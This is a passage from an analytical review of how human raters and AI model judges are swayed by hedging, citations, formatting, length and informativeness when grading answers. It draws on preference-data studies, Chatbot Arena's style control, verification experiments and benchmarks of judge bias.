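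Preference labels suggest that people penalise hedging when they have no reference answer. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. They did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95 per cent) than in chosen ones (2.72 per cent). A reward model showed the same pattern, giving average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 to hedged ones. Most of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested ranked the three kinds of statement in the same order. Plain statements may rank first because people often add "I am confident that" only when there is room for doubt.

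The judges could have inherited the penalty for hedging from people through training on preference labels. The matching order doesn't prove this, since models could also have learned from ordinary text that hedged claims are less reliable. The judges didn't reproduce people's ability to ignore tone when shown the right answer. In the judges that penalised hedging, the penalty looks more like a fixed bias than a way to save effort, although the much smaller effect in a larger Llama model suggests that capacity also matters.

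The penalty for hedging can decide which model wins a comparison. With a large Llama model as judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, but in only 22.8 per cent after Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the accuracy of newer reward models still drops by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer contains an expression of uncertainty. By that study's standard, an unbiased reward model may score a correct answer slightly lower for hedging, but should score a hedged wrong answer at least as high as one stated flatly.

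## Formatting, references and the merging of criteria

Raters can notice headings, bold text and a list of references as quickly as length or tone. They often have to score criteria such as correctness, clarity and relevance separately, but a feature that impresses them can raise every score.

### References that few people open

A reference shows readers where they could check a claim, but they still have to check it. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues devised an early test of whether graders do. A researcher adds fake references to one of two answers, changes nothing else, and counts how often the verdict moves towards the altered answer. Chen's team tried this on people and on model judges, and did the same with rich formatting. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adapted the method for model judges, using three kinds of reference: books, websites and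 quotations from famous people.

A fake reference supports nothing, so any credit graders give it must come from its mere presence. But graders change some verdicts on a second look regardless, so the count of changed verdicts needs a baseline. Suppose that 15 verdicts in 100 shift towards an answer after fake references are added to it, and that 8 in 100 shift the same way when the answers are unchanged. The references then account for only 7 of the 15.

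Votes from ordinary users suggest that irrelevant references earn credit too. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web, and found that users tended to favour answers with more citations. For some 800 conversations, a program opened the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the formula that predicts which of two answers users prefer. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users gave them nearly equal credit.

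Answers contained about six citations on average. A user working at the pace of the professional fact-checkers mentioned earlier, three minutes a claim, would need about 18 minutes to tell the useful citations from the useless ones. Someone unwilling to spend that long can only count them. But the analysis is correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

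Experts seem less swayed by length and the number of citations. Both had weaker effects on *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature, and users clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for the answers' length and content. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a second dataset of only 169 comparisons, experts penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

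The experts in both datasets had access to the cited sources and knew the subject, so the cost and capacity predictions both imply that they should rely less on the number of citations. But their questions also differed from those on Search Arena, and neither study was designed to test these predictions. Hou and colleagues also ran four model judges on the same pairs, without access to the sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured varied citations more strongly than the experts did. The same increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with the experts and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models.

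### Taking style out of a ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so a model can climb the ranking by formatting its answers attractively. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control and explained the calculation in *Does style matter?* (2024).

1. For each vote, a program counts the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers.
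2. It divides the difference in each count by the sum of the two counts. Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. The program then rescales these figures so that the features are comparable.
3. It fits a formula to all the votes: log odds that A wins = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists. Each γ measures how much a feature sways voters.
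4. It ranks the models by strength alone, as if their answers had matched in style.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer wins 56 per cent of otherwise even contests. An answer with one more unit of any kind of formatting wins less than 51 per cent. But the formatting coefficients are two to four times as large when the formula leaves out length. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so the effect of either feature can be wrongly attributed to the other.

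After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, but correcting for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

Style control has been the default view of the site's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for its own ratings. A later version, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Emojis had almost no effect, while a positive tone helped slightly. The site, now called Arena, also uses the technique for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added two terms for battles that begin in the middle of a chat. One accounts for a preference for the left-hand answer,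 and the other for whether a model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

Style control gives each feature one weight for all voters and questions, which would be the right correction if the fixed-bias account were true. Arena found in August 2025 that style had different effects on its search leaderboard, and went back to the ordinary formula there. *RSI Arena* estimated the weight of bold text at 0.22 in one stage of voting and −0.01 in another, although the margins of error overlap. Resource-rational models predict that weights vary with the task, but they could also vary because people want different things from different answers.

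The correction may also remove real information about quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) compared rankings from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Chatbot Arena, with seven tests of capability that don't depend on users' preferences. Correcting for formatting lowered the rankings' agreement with all seven. The samples of models were small and the differences may be due to chance, but one explanation is that more capable models also format their answers better.

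### Easier reading or a look of expertise

People might favour formatting because it saves them reading time. With clear headings, a user can find the paragraph about the cantons without reading about the referendum. People might also treat formatting as a cue to quality, if they have learned that careful, knowledgeable writers tend to organise their work.

Saving time is a better reason for a user to prefer a tidy answer than for a rater, because a rater who has already read both answers saves none by choosing the tidier one. The choice can save time only for users who read such answers later, and a developer would usually want the label to reflect that benefit. But a rater who takes tidiness as a sign of expertise may credit a wrong answer with accuracy.

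An experiment could separate the two by changing the cue while keeping the content and reading time the same. Researchers would write each answer in two versions with the same words, one with headings and bullet points and one in plain paragraphs. They would time a group of readers and adjust the plain version's spacing and paragraph breaks until people read both versions equally fast and understood them equally well. New raters would then compare each version with the same rival answer. If the formatted version won more often, reading time could not be the reason.

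A third version could put the same headings in the wrong places, so that it looked organised but took longer to use. If raters liked it as much as the properly organised one, they would be responding to the look of the page. If they liked it no more than plain text, ease of reading would probably matter more than appearance, unless the misplaced headings looked careless.

The researchers could also plant false claims in the answers. Raters should find more of them when formatting makes an answer easier to read, but check less and miss more when it makes the answer look expert. As with length, the researchers could check whether raters simply like formatting by telling some of them that a program had added it to randomly chosen answers, and seeing whether it still affected their grades.

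### Sixteen criteria and a few impressions

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, came closest to observing a construal in grading. They asked evaluators to score many criteria separately and explain their scores. The results give some idea of which distinctions evaluators were still making when they reached a verdict, whereas reading records show where raters looked.

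The team was made up of six researchers in communication technology at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. One collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat and hid the models' names. Three evaluated the answers, and the other two scored them as well before analysing what the evaluators had written.

| Round | Questions put to each model | What the evaluators filled in |
|---|---|---|
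| 1 | 10 about real events | 16 criteria, each scored from one to five, with reasons |
| 2 | 7 about everyday problems | 20 questions, each scored from one to five, with reasons |
| 3 | 6 meant to mislead the model | Whether the answer had any errors, and a description |

In the first two rounds, the evaluators tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality. Gemini wrote 1,551 words about the rights of bus passengers, and Le Chat wrote 386. The evaluators were generally satisfied with Gemini's answer, although the analysts thought its quality did not match its length. DeepSeek's answer about the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal was missing 48 of its sources, yet its average score was close to five. One evaluator called the two available references credible.

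The evaluators also merged the criteria. They justified scores for correctness by how detailed an answer was, and scores for relevance by whether it was consistent. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators reduced the long list to a few overall impressions, such as how complete, clear and natural an answer seemed. A resource-rational model would predict something similar, because keeping 20 separate judgements in mind for every answer takes a lot of effort. In the second round, each evaluator had to give 560 scores, across four models, seven questions and 20 items. Both evaluators and analysts said the load was overwhelming.

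This is still weak evidence. There were only three evaluators, all members of the research team, and the study lists which criteria they confused without counting how often. Some of the confusion may have come from the form. In the first round, the question for up-to-dateness was whether the answer showed any sign of lacking data, with no mention of dates. An evaluator who responded by discussing completeness may have understood the question. The researchers also changed both the form and the questions between rounds, so the results can't show whether a shorter form would have reduced the merging. They did not set out to test a resource-rational model.

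### One impression, five scores

The halo effect is psychologists' term for the influence of one overall impression on separate scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike's 1920 work on it. In construal terms, the grader represents a single quantity and works out every score from it.

Merging criteria into one overall judgment can be an efficient way to grade. Suppose that a rubric has five items, each with a correlation of 0.8 with an answer's overall quality, and that the items are otherwise uncorrelated. A grader who knows only the overall quality can account for 64 per cent of the variation in each item (0.8²) and 90 per cent of the variation in the total, because the variation specific to each item partly cancels out when the items are added. Judging all five items separately therefore adds little if a developer uses only the total.

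The grader's score for an individual item can still be badly wrong. Suppose scores on each item average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and answer B in the Swiss example looks 1.5 standard deviations better than average. The grader's best guess for every item is then 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.2.

| Item | Score from one impression | Score after checking the item |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.2 | 1 |
| Relevant | 4.2 | 3 |
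| Complete | 4.2 | 4 |
| Clear | 4.2 | 5 |
| Well organised | 4.2 | 5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The average is only 0.6 too high, but the correctness score is 3.2 too high. A developer who trained a model on the correctness score would reward it for a wrong date.

Similar scores don't prove that a grader has merged the items, since good answers are often good in several ways. In this example, a perfect grader's scores on any two items would correlate at 0.64. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much similarity to expect and look for any excess. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for 12 model judges that scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria. With essay quality and judge severity accounted for, the residual scores still had an average correlation of 0.26.

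Trained people also show the effect. On two sets of English essays, the model judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37, and the human raters' figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. An earlier comparison across different essays suggested that models might be worse than people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the figures depend heavily on how the analysis is set up.

When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, processing the essay five times instead of once, the median excess correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This drop fits the idea that graders merge criteria to save effort, but separate calls also prevent a judge from matching each new score to the ones it has just written.

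### What a rubric can change

A rubric can make checking easier by including the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), model judges marked exam answers. With a rubric, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones and showed no bias towards length. Without it, scores rose, the judges disagreed more, and more reasoning made a difference, which it had not done with the rubric. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric. The evaluators in Aveiro had many criteria but no official answers, so each criterion added a check without making any check easier.

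A checklist can also add a neglected element to a grader's construal. The experts who judged scholarly answers rarely noticed invented citations until researchers gave them a list of possible errors. But graders may then neglect whatever the list leaves out. If a rubric for the Swiss question gave points for background, organisation and references but none for the year, answer B would win even if the grader checked every item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes this problem and warns that adding criteria creates more ways for them to interfere with one another.

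A rubric also doesn't give raters more time. A rater with two minutes per pair can fill in five boxes, but if looking up the year takes three minutes, the rater will have to base the correctness score on something else.

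## What changes when checking costs more, pays more or gets more time

The studies of length, tone and formatting mostly varied the answers, not the conditions under which they were graded. Several recent experiments instead varied the effort required, the reward or the time available when people checked an AI's work or used its help, but few had people choose between two long answers.

### Ten tables of emissions figures

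Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. Each table had a figure above it that an AI had supposedly read from the table, and the person had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. The task resembles the step of checking a single claim when grading the Swiss pair, except that the source was already on the screen.

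The researchers varied three things independently, which produced eight groups. They measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

| What varied | Half the participants | The other half | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging an error | Only had to flag it | Also had to type the right figure | Fewer flags, both correct and mistaken |
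| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | None |
| First three figures | All right | All wrong | None |

Beck and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, which they derived from research on surveys and social psychology rather than from resource-rational theory. Still, their hypotheses about typing and the bonus are close to the theory's cost and stakes predictions.

### The price of flagging an error

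People who had to type the right figure accepted more wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. In a regression that allowed for differences between participants, they still flagged fewer figures and raised fewer false alarms, but the difference in accuracy disappeared.

A simple calculation predicts this pattern. Let p be a person's estimate of the probability that the figure is wrong, v the value of a correct verdict, and k the effort of typing. Accepting the figure is worth (1 − p)v and flagging it is worth pv − k, so the person should flag it only if

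p > ½ + k/(2v)

If flagging a figure required no typing, the person would flag it whenever it was more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. If the effort of typing offsets a fifth of the value of a correct verdict, that threshold rises to 60 per cent, and the person accepts some figures that are probably wrong. Correct flags and false alarms both become rarer.

A fixed tendency to trust the AI would not depend on whether there was a box to fill in, so this result counts against the simplest fixed-bias account. It only partly supports the cost prediction, because typing made errors harder to report, not harder to find. Having to type may also have discouraged checking, since there is little point in people finding errors they would not bother to report, but the verdicts alone cannot show this. People who looked for the right figure may also have found that the AI's figure was correct, which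 would explain some of the drop in false alarms.

A developer would create the same imbalance by asking raters for a written explanation only when they marked an answer wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

### A prize worth seven and a half pence

The bonus did not improve accuracy, but this is weak evidence against the stakes prediction because the incentive was so small. An average participant had a one in ten chance of winning 75 pence, so the bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average, or less than a penny a table.

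The incentive to try harder depends on how much the extra effort raises the chance of winning. If taking more care doubled that chance from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected gain would again be 7.5 pence. Participants spent about nine minutes on the ten tables and received £1.95, or roughly 20 pence a minute. At that rate, 7.5 pence pays for 22 seconds of extra care, or about two seconds a table on top of the 55 they already spent. Anyone who thought the top tenth was out of reach had no incentive to take more care.

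A bonus for each correct verdict would have been a stronger test. If an extra minute on a table raised the chance of a correct verdict by ten percentage points, that minute would be worth spending once the bonus reached £2.

### Errors that care alone may not catch

Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best and were limited by ability. The detection rates give this some support. Participants spotted 82 per cent of errors in the digits and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, which appeared at the bottom of every screen.

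This order fits the prediction about effort, since applying an unfamiliar rule takes more thought than comparing digits. It would also appear if everyone tried equally hard but few people understood the rules. Responses to one table, from the company BlackBerry, suggest that the problem was understanding. The AI's figure was right, but to see this, people had to know about two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79 per cent flagged the figure as wrong. Someone who wanted to save effort would have accepted it, especially if flagging it meant typing another one. These people had looked at the table, but their construal left out the distinction between the two methods, and a larger bonus would not have taught it to them.

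In the theory, higher stakes change behaviour only if more effort improves accuracy. Time spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy, although people who took longer did somewhat better once the regression controlled for other differences between them. The lack of an effect from pay is therefore weak evidence against the prediction that higher stakes change behaviour. It does not support the prediction either, and an experiment with a large bonus and errors that people could catch with more care might still have found no effect.

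The results for the first three figures are harder to reconcile with the validity prediction. Someone who has just caught the AI in three errors should trust it less, yet people whose first three figures were all wrong treated the rest much as the others did. A strong prior could explain this. Suppose a person expects the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time. Three errors in a row would lower that expectation to 50 per cent if it rested on the equivalent of five past cases, but only to 75 per cent if it rested on fifty. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people examined each table afresh, in which case the AI's track record would have added little to what they could see in the source on the screen.

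Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures. This fits the idea of a strong prior, but the researchers did not assign people's attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways.

### Larger rewards

Other experiments with pay have had mixed results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits before deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. Its framework is close to the resource-rational one. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), that research found that larger rewards for good performance reduce over-reliance. But in *Human-AI Complementarity*'s own experiment, raters offered a bonus for accuracy were no more accurate overall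 and relied on the AI's help just as much. The bonus did seem to help on harder items, though the evidence was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Stakes had a clearer effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When money depended on their answers, people asked for AI advice less often. Those who received advice were more likely to override it and gave more correct answers. This gives the stakes prediction some support in cases where people could do better by thinking for themselves. But even with money at stake, people who received advice were still less willing to withhold judgement than people without it.

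### Ten minutes or thirty

A time limit caps how much checking is possible. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as a city councillor, decide whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted, and explain the decision in an essay. Participants were given seven documents of uneven quality as evidence, including a government brochure and a campaign group's pamphlet.

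Participants had either ten or thirty minutes. In a pilot study with no time limit, people took about twenty minutes. Some participants could use a chatbot with access to all the documents, either the whole time or only during the first or last third, and others had no chatbot. Afterwards, they rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance.

| Chatbot | Time | Ratings that were correct | Trustworthiness ratings that were correct |
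|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| None | 30 minutes | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| Throughout | 10 minutes | 34.1% | 28.3% |
| Throughout | 30 minutes | 39.5% | 34.0% |

More time improved the ratings, as the capacity prediction implies. People stayed on the task until the time ran out, so they gave up nothing by reading another document. The scores were low partly because unread documents counted as wrong. After ten minutes, people did little better than someone guessing between trustworthy, mixed and untrustworthy, who would be right a third of the time.

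With thirty minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged trustworthiness less accurately than people without it. Zhi and colleagues urge caution because the effect was modest and the other ratings showed no such difference. But the chatbot users also consulted fewer documents while writing, an average of 2.4 compared with 3.6. This makes sense for someone trying to save effort, because a summary that supplies much of what the essay needs makes opening the document less useful. However, a summary may leave out the signs that a source is unreliable. More than a third of these users said they had used the chatbot to verify or clarify facts, so they may have done some of their checking without opening the documents.

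Extra time did not make people's essays more balanced. Without the chatbot, ten-minute essays contained 3.0 valid arguments on average and thirty-minute essays 5.1, while the gap between the numbers of arguments for and against the offer grew from 2.5 to 4.4. If every argument was either for or against, the side with more arguments gained two and the other side gained less than a tenth of one. This may be partly because the essay had to explain a decision. But people who had thirty minutes and could use the chatbot only in the last ten had a gap of 3.4, with about as many arguments in total as those who had thirty minutes without it. Some of them asked the chatbot for pros and cons and added points they had missed.

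The results suggest that how people use extra time matters as much as how much they have, although the participants were not grading the chatbot's answers and the researchers were not testing resource-rational theory.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined this directly with people judging a model's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants went through three steps.

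1. They estimated the probability that each option was correct.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and gave a new estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions.
3. They researched the question online for about twenty minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

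In an exploratory analysis, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But their final accuracy was 74 per cent without the list and 73 per cent with it, about what they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers. Ten other people who never saw the model's answers also reached 73 per cent.

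Confidence in wrong answers rose even when participants could earn bonuses for correct ones. The first 67 participants received $17.50 per question. The other 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer, but their accuracy was 74 to 75 per cent, compared with 72 to 74 per cent in the first group. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bonuses, because the instructions also differed between the groups.

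The $15 bonus was far larger than the one in *Bias in the Loop*, but still a modest incentive to question the model. Always accepting the model's answer would earn the bonus three times out of four, or $11.25 per question on average. Perfect research could add only $3.75, about eleven minutes' pay at $20 an hour. The researchers let this group go beyond twenty minutes, but few people did.

Participants' accounts suggest how their confidence grew. Recchia and colleagues report that when people found nothing to contradict the model, they often took this as support for it. One participant, who had been given a wrong answer, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and decided that it must be correct. Some people even set out to find agreement. A respondent in the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described looking for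 "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying".

A rater could make the same mistake with answer B in the Swiss example. A search for the 1959 referendum on votes for Swiss women will turn up plenty of pages, because the referendum did take place. The rater may count them in B's favour, even though this search could not have shown that B is wrong. A search for the year Swiss women gained the vote could show this and takes no longer. It gives 1971.

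People also have trouble telling which answers need checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51 per cent of users said they check selectively, and one said they check only when an answer seems wrong or unclear. This saves effort but misses wrong answers that read well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how much people checked right and wrong answers when the model's uncertainty was hidden. When people could see how uncertain the model was about particular relations within an answer, they searched the web about twice as often for wrong answers as for right ones.

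### A strong prior or a separate bias

The freelancers had good reason to trust the model at first, since they knew that it was usually right and most of them knew little about the subjects. A strong prior of this kind can explain why people check too little. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a formal model of how people check AI, also assumes that they examine an AI's output when they doubt it. But a strong prior cannot by itself explain why confidence in wrong answers rose during the research. By Bayes' rule,

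log odds after = log odds before + log(P(findings if the answer is right) / P(findings if it is wrong))

The prior affects only the first term on the right-hand side. The second term produces the change, and if people judge their findings correctly, it is negative on average when the answer is wrong, no matter how strong the prior is.

The ten people who worked without the model give a rough idea of how far confidence should have fallen. Suppose a participant is 75 per cent confident in the model and then does independent research that is right 73 per cent of the time. Confidence should rise to 89 per cent if the research agrees with the model and fall to 53 per cent if it disagrees. When the model is wrong, the research will disagree 73 per cent of the time, so the average log odds will fall from 1.10 to 0.64, or about 65 per cent confidence.

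In this example, the participant still sides with the model every time, because 53 per cent is more than half, and so is right 75 per cent of the time. The accuracy of about 74 per cent in the experiment therefore does not prove that research was biased. The evidence of a problem is that confidence in wrong answers went up.

The example assumes that independent research works as well on the questions the model got wrong as on the rest. It may not, because those questions could be harder, or the web pages about them could be misleading. Confidence in the model's wrong answers could then rise even if people looked for evidence impartially. Researchers could test this by checking how the ten unaided people did on the twelve questions the model got wrong.

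People may also overestimate how likely their research is to expose an error. Suppose a participant starts out 75 per cent confident in the model's answer, or at odds of three to one, and believes that a search for contradicting evidence would expose a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Finding nothing should then raise the odds to 3/0.4, or 7.5 to one, which is 88 per cent. If searches in fact expose only 10 per cent of wrong answers, finding nothing justifies only 77 per cent. In that case, nine out of ten people who research a wrong answer will find nothing and become too confident. This mistake is plausible on specialised questions. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the model's suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

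A resource-rational model can therefore reproduce the result if it combines a strong prior with an exaggerated belief in how well searching exposes mistakes. People could have acquired that belief from everyday questions, where a quick search often does expose a mistake. The model also needs a reason for the belief to persist, such as a lack of feedback. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, includes a related process. Its simulated user updates its trust even after accepting an item unchecked, but gives that item less weight than a checked one. If each unchecked item counted for three-tenths of a checked one, ten items without an obvious error would raise trust from 3:1 (75 per cent) to 6:1 (86 per cent).

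The freelancers' searches for evidence that agreed with the model are harder to explain as a way to save effort. Under the stopping rule described earlier, information is valuable only if it might change the decision, so someone who trusts the model should either stop or look for evidence against it. Looking for agreement makes sense only if it is much easier. It may be easier because the model's answer supplies names and claims to type into a search engine, while the searcher has to come up with a case for the other option unaided. The freelancers also had to spend time on research to be paid, and looking up the model's claims was an easy way to fill that time.

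An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues is weak evidence that easier access to the opposing case helps. 192 people discussed questions with a weaker model, and half first read arguments for both options. Those who did moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but they were not more accurate overall. Offering a £6 bonus had no significant effect, but people could earn it only if the model they had talked to then did much better on similar questions by imitating their questioning, and nobody earned it.

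To test for a separate bias, researchers could give everyone the same web pages instead of letting them search. Everyone would rate how strongly each page supported either option, half would then be told which answer the model had chosen, and everyone would rate the pages again. Knowing the model's answer may reasonably make people more confident in it, but it gives them no reason to rate the same page as stronger evidence. If they did, they would be weighing evidence with a bias that saving effort does not explain. If their ratings stayed the same, the problem would be what people search for and how much they infer from finding nothing, and feedback on how often such searches miss errors should reduce it.

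## Model judges and the limits of their computation

Model judges don't get tired or bored, and they aren't paid by the hour. A human rater may skip the end of the second answer to save time, but a language model processes every word of both answers before it gives a verdict. Model judges still favour many of the same features as people do. Resource-rational models can explain this only if some resource also limits model judges, even though they feel no effort.

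### What a model can run short of

A language model passes each token it reads or writes through a fixed number of layers. A judge that gives its verdict immediately has to compare the answers within those layers. It can't stop early on an easy pair or work longer on a hard one, and it gains nothing by leaving computation unused. A judge that writes out its reasoning first gets more computation, because each extra token requires another pass through the layers. It can also write down intermediate results, such as the correct year, and use them later.

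The cost term in the value of representation therefore means something different for a model than for a person. If a judge answers without reasoning first, a check either fits within the model's layers or doesn't, and skipping it saves no computation. If a judge reasons first, the developer pays for every token, but training gives the model an incentive to be brief only if it rewards brevity.

Computational rationality, the search for the program that performs best within given limits, suits model judges better because training is also a search for such a program. If picking the longer answer works nearly as well on the training data as a difficult check, training may produce a judge that does that. The judge would have learned this shortcut during training, so it would save no effort by using it when it grades.

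### Inheritance or limits

The biases of model judges have two main explanations, which make different predictions. The first is that developers train language models on preference labels, so a model may inherit the raters' mistakes along with their standards. The second is that judges have limits of their own. A model may have too little computation to carry out a check, or it may have learned a shortcut that worked in training instead of learning to check.

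| Test | Inheritance predicts | The judge's own limits predict |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same model on different preference labels | Biases follow the labels | Biases persist where the model can't check |
| Let the same model reason for longer | Biases stay | Biases shrink where reasoning can check the answer |
| Compare the judge with people | They favour the same features | The judge favours whatever went with quality in its training |

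Both explanations can be true of the same judge. A model with little capacity for checking would have more use for a shortcut, and biased labels would make the shortcut look better than it is.

### Judges that barely use the picture

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut of this kind in judges that process both text and images. The judges compared two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. Answer A correctly said that the name wasn't visible, while answer B gave a name and added that it was inscribed on a bench. Raters preferred A, but the judge chose B. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the picture didn't show the name.

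The researchers measured how much judges used the pictures with an image reliance score:

accuracy with the picture − accuracy without it

Accuracy means agreement with the raters' preference labels. On the main benchmark, GPT-4o scored 66.5 per cent with the pictures and 65.5 per cent without them, so its image reliance score was one point. Across six models and two benchmarks, the highest image reliance score was about four points, and two models did slightly better on the main benchmark without the pictures.

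Zou and colleagues then split the pairs by informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts or examples. GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture. Raters had preferred that answer in 68 per cent of pairs and the other in 32 per cent.

| Raters preferred | Share of pairs | GPT-4o agreed with them |
|---|---|---|
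| The more informative answer | 68% | 85.3% |
| The less informative answer | 32% | 26.3% |

The study measures informativeness bias as the gap between the two accuracies, which is 59 points. The overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs, and here it is about 66 per cent (0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3). If informativeness were misleading in half of the pairs, the same judge would score 56 per cent. The researchers confirmed this by removing pairs until the two groups were the same size, which lowered the judges' accuracy from above 65 per cent to around 55.

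Informativeness had a cue validity of 68 per cent in this benchmark, so a program that always picked the more informative answer would have beaten GPT-4o without looking at the pictures. A judge can therefore score fairly well from the cue alone, and if its training data had a similar mix, training would have done little to make it look further. However, the drop to 55 per cent doesn't test the validity prediction, because a model judge doesn't learn from one pair to the next unless its prompt includes the earlier results.

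The size of the bias is open to question. GPT-4o labeled which answers were more informative and was also one of the judges, so its gap may reflect agreement with its own labels. But the other judges had large gaps too, from 41 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 60 for a LLaVA model. The study also treats the raters as unbiased by definition. The usual prompt for such judges lists depth and level of detail among the criteria, so some of the preference for informative answers comes from following instructions. Length explains only part of the preference, since GPT-4o's gap fell from 59 to 45 points when the researchers kept only pairs of similar length.

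Their remedy, called BIRCH, makes the judge check the answers before it compares them.

1. The judge corrects each answer against the picture and removes claims that the picture doesn't support.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one reference text.
3. It compares the original answers with this text and chooses.

With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5 to 75.8 per cent. On pairs where informativeness was misleading, it rose from 26 to 45 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. BIRCH also roughly doubled the time one small model took to reach each verdict.

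Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers also had GPT-4o describe the picture before judging, which takes additional tokens, and its accuracy fell to 65.8 per cent. When it answered the question itself and used that answer as a reference, it caught more errors but also rejected correct details that its own answer had left out, and its accuracy was 65.1 per cent. The extra computation helped when the judge used it to check the claims it was judging. In the Swiss example, a judge might be able to give the correct year, 1971, and still choose answer B, because its usual procedure doesn't require it to check the year in B.

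### Length, assertiveness and concreteness

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents *JudgeBiasBench*, a set of tests for 12 biases in 18 judges, seven of them reward models. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had compared. To test for biases of style, they had a language model rewrite both answers, adding a feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. For assertiveness, the worse answer might begin with "undoubtedly", and for concreteness, it gained specific figures and technical terms. A stronger model then reassessed each pair, and the researchers dropped any pair in which that model no longer preferred the better answer.

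All tests except those of length used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. This limit is loose, and it was applied before the rewriting, which could add words. Some of the effect attributed to concreteness may therefore be due to length.

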